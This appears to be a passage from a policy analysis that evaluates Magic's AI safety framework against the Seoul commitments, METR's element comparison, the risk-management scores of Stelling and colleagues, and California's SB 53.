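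Magic is weakest on transparency. It has no plan for telling the American government, or anyone else outside the company, that a model has crossed a threshold. It also hasn't said whether outsiders check that it follows its framework. The eighth commitment would be easier to meet, since signatories need only explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", and a company could comply by stating that no outsider does these checks.

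Magic's one good defence is that the pledges apply only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company without such a model has little to assess yet, which supports Magic's decision to postpone its detailed tests.

Magic's policy and the Seoul commitments do not take effect at quite the same level of capability. In July 2024, a Magic model that scored 49 per cent on LiveCodeBench would have matched the best public model at coding but fallen below Magic's own 50 per cent trigger. The Seoul pledge to assess a model before release might have applied to it, although a model that does little except write code is arguably not general-purpose, as the pledge requires. Now, Magic's fixed trigger would also apply to a model too weak for the Seoul pledges to cover.

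### Seven elements out of nine

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR checked each for nine common elements but did not grade the frameworks. It found seven of the elements in Magic's: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations, accountability and a process for updates. It did not find conditions for halting deployment or full capability elicitation.

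Six developers have all nine elements and Amazon has eight, so Magic ranks eighth, ahead of xAI, Naver, Nvidia and Cohere. The list slightly favours Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which still have every element, because METR began in 2024 by describing what their frameworks had in common.

The policy lacks a commitment on elicitation, but the other omission is doubtful. METR was looking for commitments to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before adequate mitigations are in place. Magic writes that mitigations "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use" if its evaluations find such capabilities, which is effectively a condition on deployment. METR quotes this sentence, but in its chapter on mitigations.

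METR was more generous to other companies. It credits Naver, a South Korean internet company, for writing that it "should only deploy AI systems if those safeguards have proven effective". Naver asks for evidence that the safeguards work, which Magic does not, but Naver's "should" is weaker than Magic's "will be required". METR credits xAI partly for a rule that a system must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK before release. If that counts as a condition for halting deployment, Magic's sentence ought to count too, which would bring Magic's total to eight.

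METR's reading has some support. Magic's condition covers only wide use, and Magic has no rule for withdrawing a model that customers already have. Anthropic promised to replace such a model with a weaker one if it could not make the model safe enough by other means. But METR does not require a withdrawal rule from every company it credits; Naver's quoted passage doesn't contain one.

A yes-or-no count also gives a vague promise the same credit as a detailed one. Magic and Anthropic both get a tick for accountability, although Anthropic has an officer responsible for its policy and Magic has a staff member who sends the Board a quarterly report. METR says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing its substance.

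### Eleven per cent

Stelling and colleagues graded the substance of the same twelve frameworks, or at least their level of detail, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0 on a criterion if it does not mention it, 25 per cent if it covers it partly and in little detail, and 100 per cent if it has almost no room for improvement. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total.

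| Dimension | Magic | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 12% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 14% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 10% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 11% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Magic comes tenth, just above Naver on 10 per cent and Cohere on 8 per cent. No company does well, and one that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

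Stelling and colleagues give Magic particular credit for involving outsiders. Experts will advise on its dangerous capability evaluations, and the Board must approve changes to the coding benchmarks with advice from external specialists. This praise is relative to other companies, as Magic scores 25 per cent for having third parties vet its tests and only G42 scores as high. They want to know who the experts are, how independent they would be, and whether they would review the finished tests or only help write them.

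They also commend Magic for using numbers. Its LiveCodeBench trigger scores 25 per cent under the criterion for quantitative risk indicators, and no company scores higher. Magic gains marks because anyone can check a model against the 50 per cent threshold, and because it compares its models with public ones. It loses marks for keeping its private benchmarks secret and not explaining its choice of public test. The score seems about right, because a precise number is of limited use when it measures the wrong thing.

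Magic also gets 25 per cent for its stopping rules. It gets credit for its firm commitment to halt if evaluations are missing, but loses marks because its rule for bad results is vaguer. Google DeepMind gets only 10 per cent, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI share the top score of 50 per cent.

A third score looks too high. Stelling and colleagues give Magic 50 per cent for evaluation frequency, although its quarterly duty is only to report coding scores to the Board. A score of zero would lower Magic's total by a little over half a point, to roughly the same level as Naver's. An error of that size changes nothing important, but it is a reason not to read much into a one-point difference between companies.

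### Where Magic loses most marks

Magic scores 4 per cent on risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. For an attack on a power grid, the steps might be finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, getting past the operators' defences and keeping the power off. A company would then estimate how much its model helps with each step, and could set its thresholds where the help becomes dangerous. Magic names the attackers and the outcome but leaves out the steps between. Stelling and colleagues think Magic probably does some of this work internally, but it describes no method. Meta scores highest, at 41 per cent, because it publishes threat scenarios and the abilities each would require.

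The lack of such a model also makes Magic's thresholds harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues looked for a risk tolerance, the most harm a company is prepared to risk, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Magic's policy contains only hints of one. They gave it 10 per cent because its phrase about an undergraduate having a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure attaches some likelihood to a scenario. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero.

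On governance, Magic loses marks because it has no internal audit and nobody whose job is to challenge management. It scores zero on sharing information with governments and other companies. Its best governance mark is 50 per cent, for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Google DeepMind gets the same mark for this.

Magic falls furthest below the median in risk treatment, largely because it promised to specify most of its mitigations later, and Stelling and colleagues cannot give marks for measures it has yet to choose. They also give it zero for showing that its safeguards would be sufficient and for checking that they continue to work.

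### How far to trust the grades

The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They grade only what companies write in their frameworks, so the grades do not show whether Magic does more than it says or another company does less. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The study also does not assess whether the commitments are adequate, so a company could earn marks for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

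The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. Magic's score of 11 per cent means that it has written down very little of what a regulator in an older industry would expect to read, not that it does only 11 per cent of what is necessary for safety.

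SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score so that others can check them. The scores most relevant to Magic show no obvious favouritism. G42 and Magic both get 25 per cent for their stopping rules, although G42's rule is firmer. Still, an assessor that helps to write a framework will tend to include what it later looks for.

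Assessors rank companies differently when they look at different evidence. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. A broader assessment would probably not raise Magic's score much, because it has published so little else about safety.

### Is this fair to a small company?

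Some of the criteria suit a large company better, such as those for a management risk committee, a central risk department and an internal audit team, which together might require half of Magic's staff. However, Magic has little ground to object to the comparison with nuclear power, because it has said that advanced AI deserves the same sensitivity.

Size explains only part of the result. Averaged across the three dimensions other than governance, Magic still scores 11 per cent and ranks tenth. Google DeepMind, which has Google's resources, scores only 12 per cent on governance, two percentage points more than Magic. It has several safety councils, but its framework refers mostly to "appropriate" governance bodies without saying which ones. A small company could have scored higher on governance by clearly describing a simple arrangement.

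Magic's lack of a frontier model is a better excuse. Stelling and colleagues want companies to plan their mitigations before they develop a model, and they make no allowance for developers whose models are far behind. But METR's template for such developers lets them run tests that need few resources until their models improve. Magic also wrote its policy before eight of the other eleven companies had published a framework, and the study compares it with revised versions of the three earlier frameworks.

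But many of the missing items would have been easy to include. Magic could have named the person responsible for risk, explained why it left out chemical weapons, and said which government office it would call if a model crossed a threshold. A founder could have drafted all of this in an afternoon, without a frontier model or a large staff. Although it is harsh to mark Magic down for lacking an audit department, these omissions justify its low grade, whatever one thinks of the exact figure.

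### Does the law apply?

The Seoul pledges carry no penalty if Magic ignores them. But California, where MLex says Magic is based, has a law called SB 53 that requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though they add that it's legally unclear what would count as a violation.

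Magic's conditions apply mainly to release, which is the gap that matters most for its plan to automate its own research. SB 53 would also address this gap, because it requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews risks and mitigations before it uses a model extensively inside the company, as well as before release.

Magic probably doesn't count as a "large" developer, since it had no revenue in mid-2024 and has no known product today, but that depends on the law's definition. If it doesn't count, California cannot fine it under this provision for breaking its AGI Readiness Policy, and the policy remains a voluntary promise.
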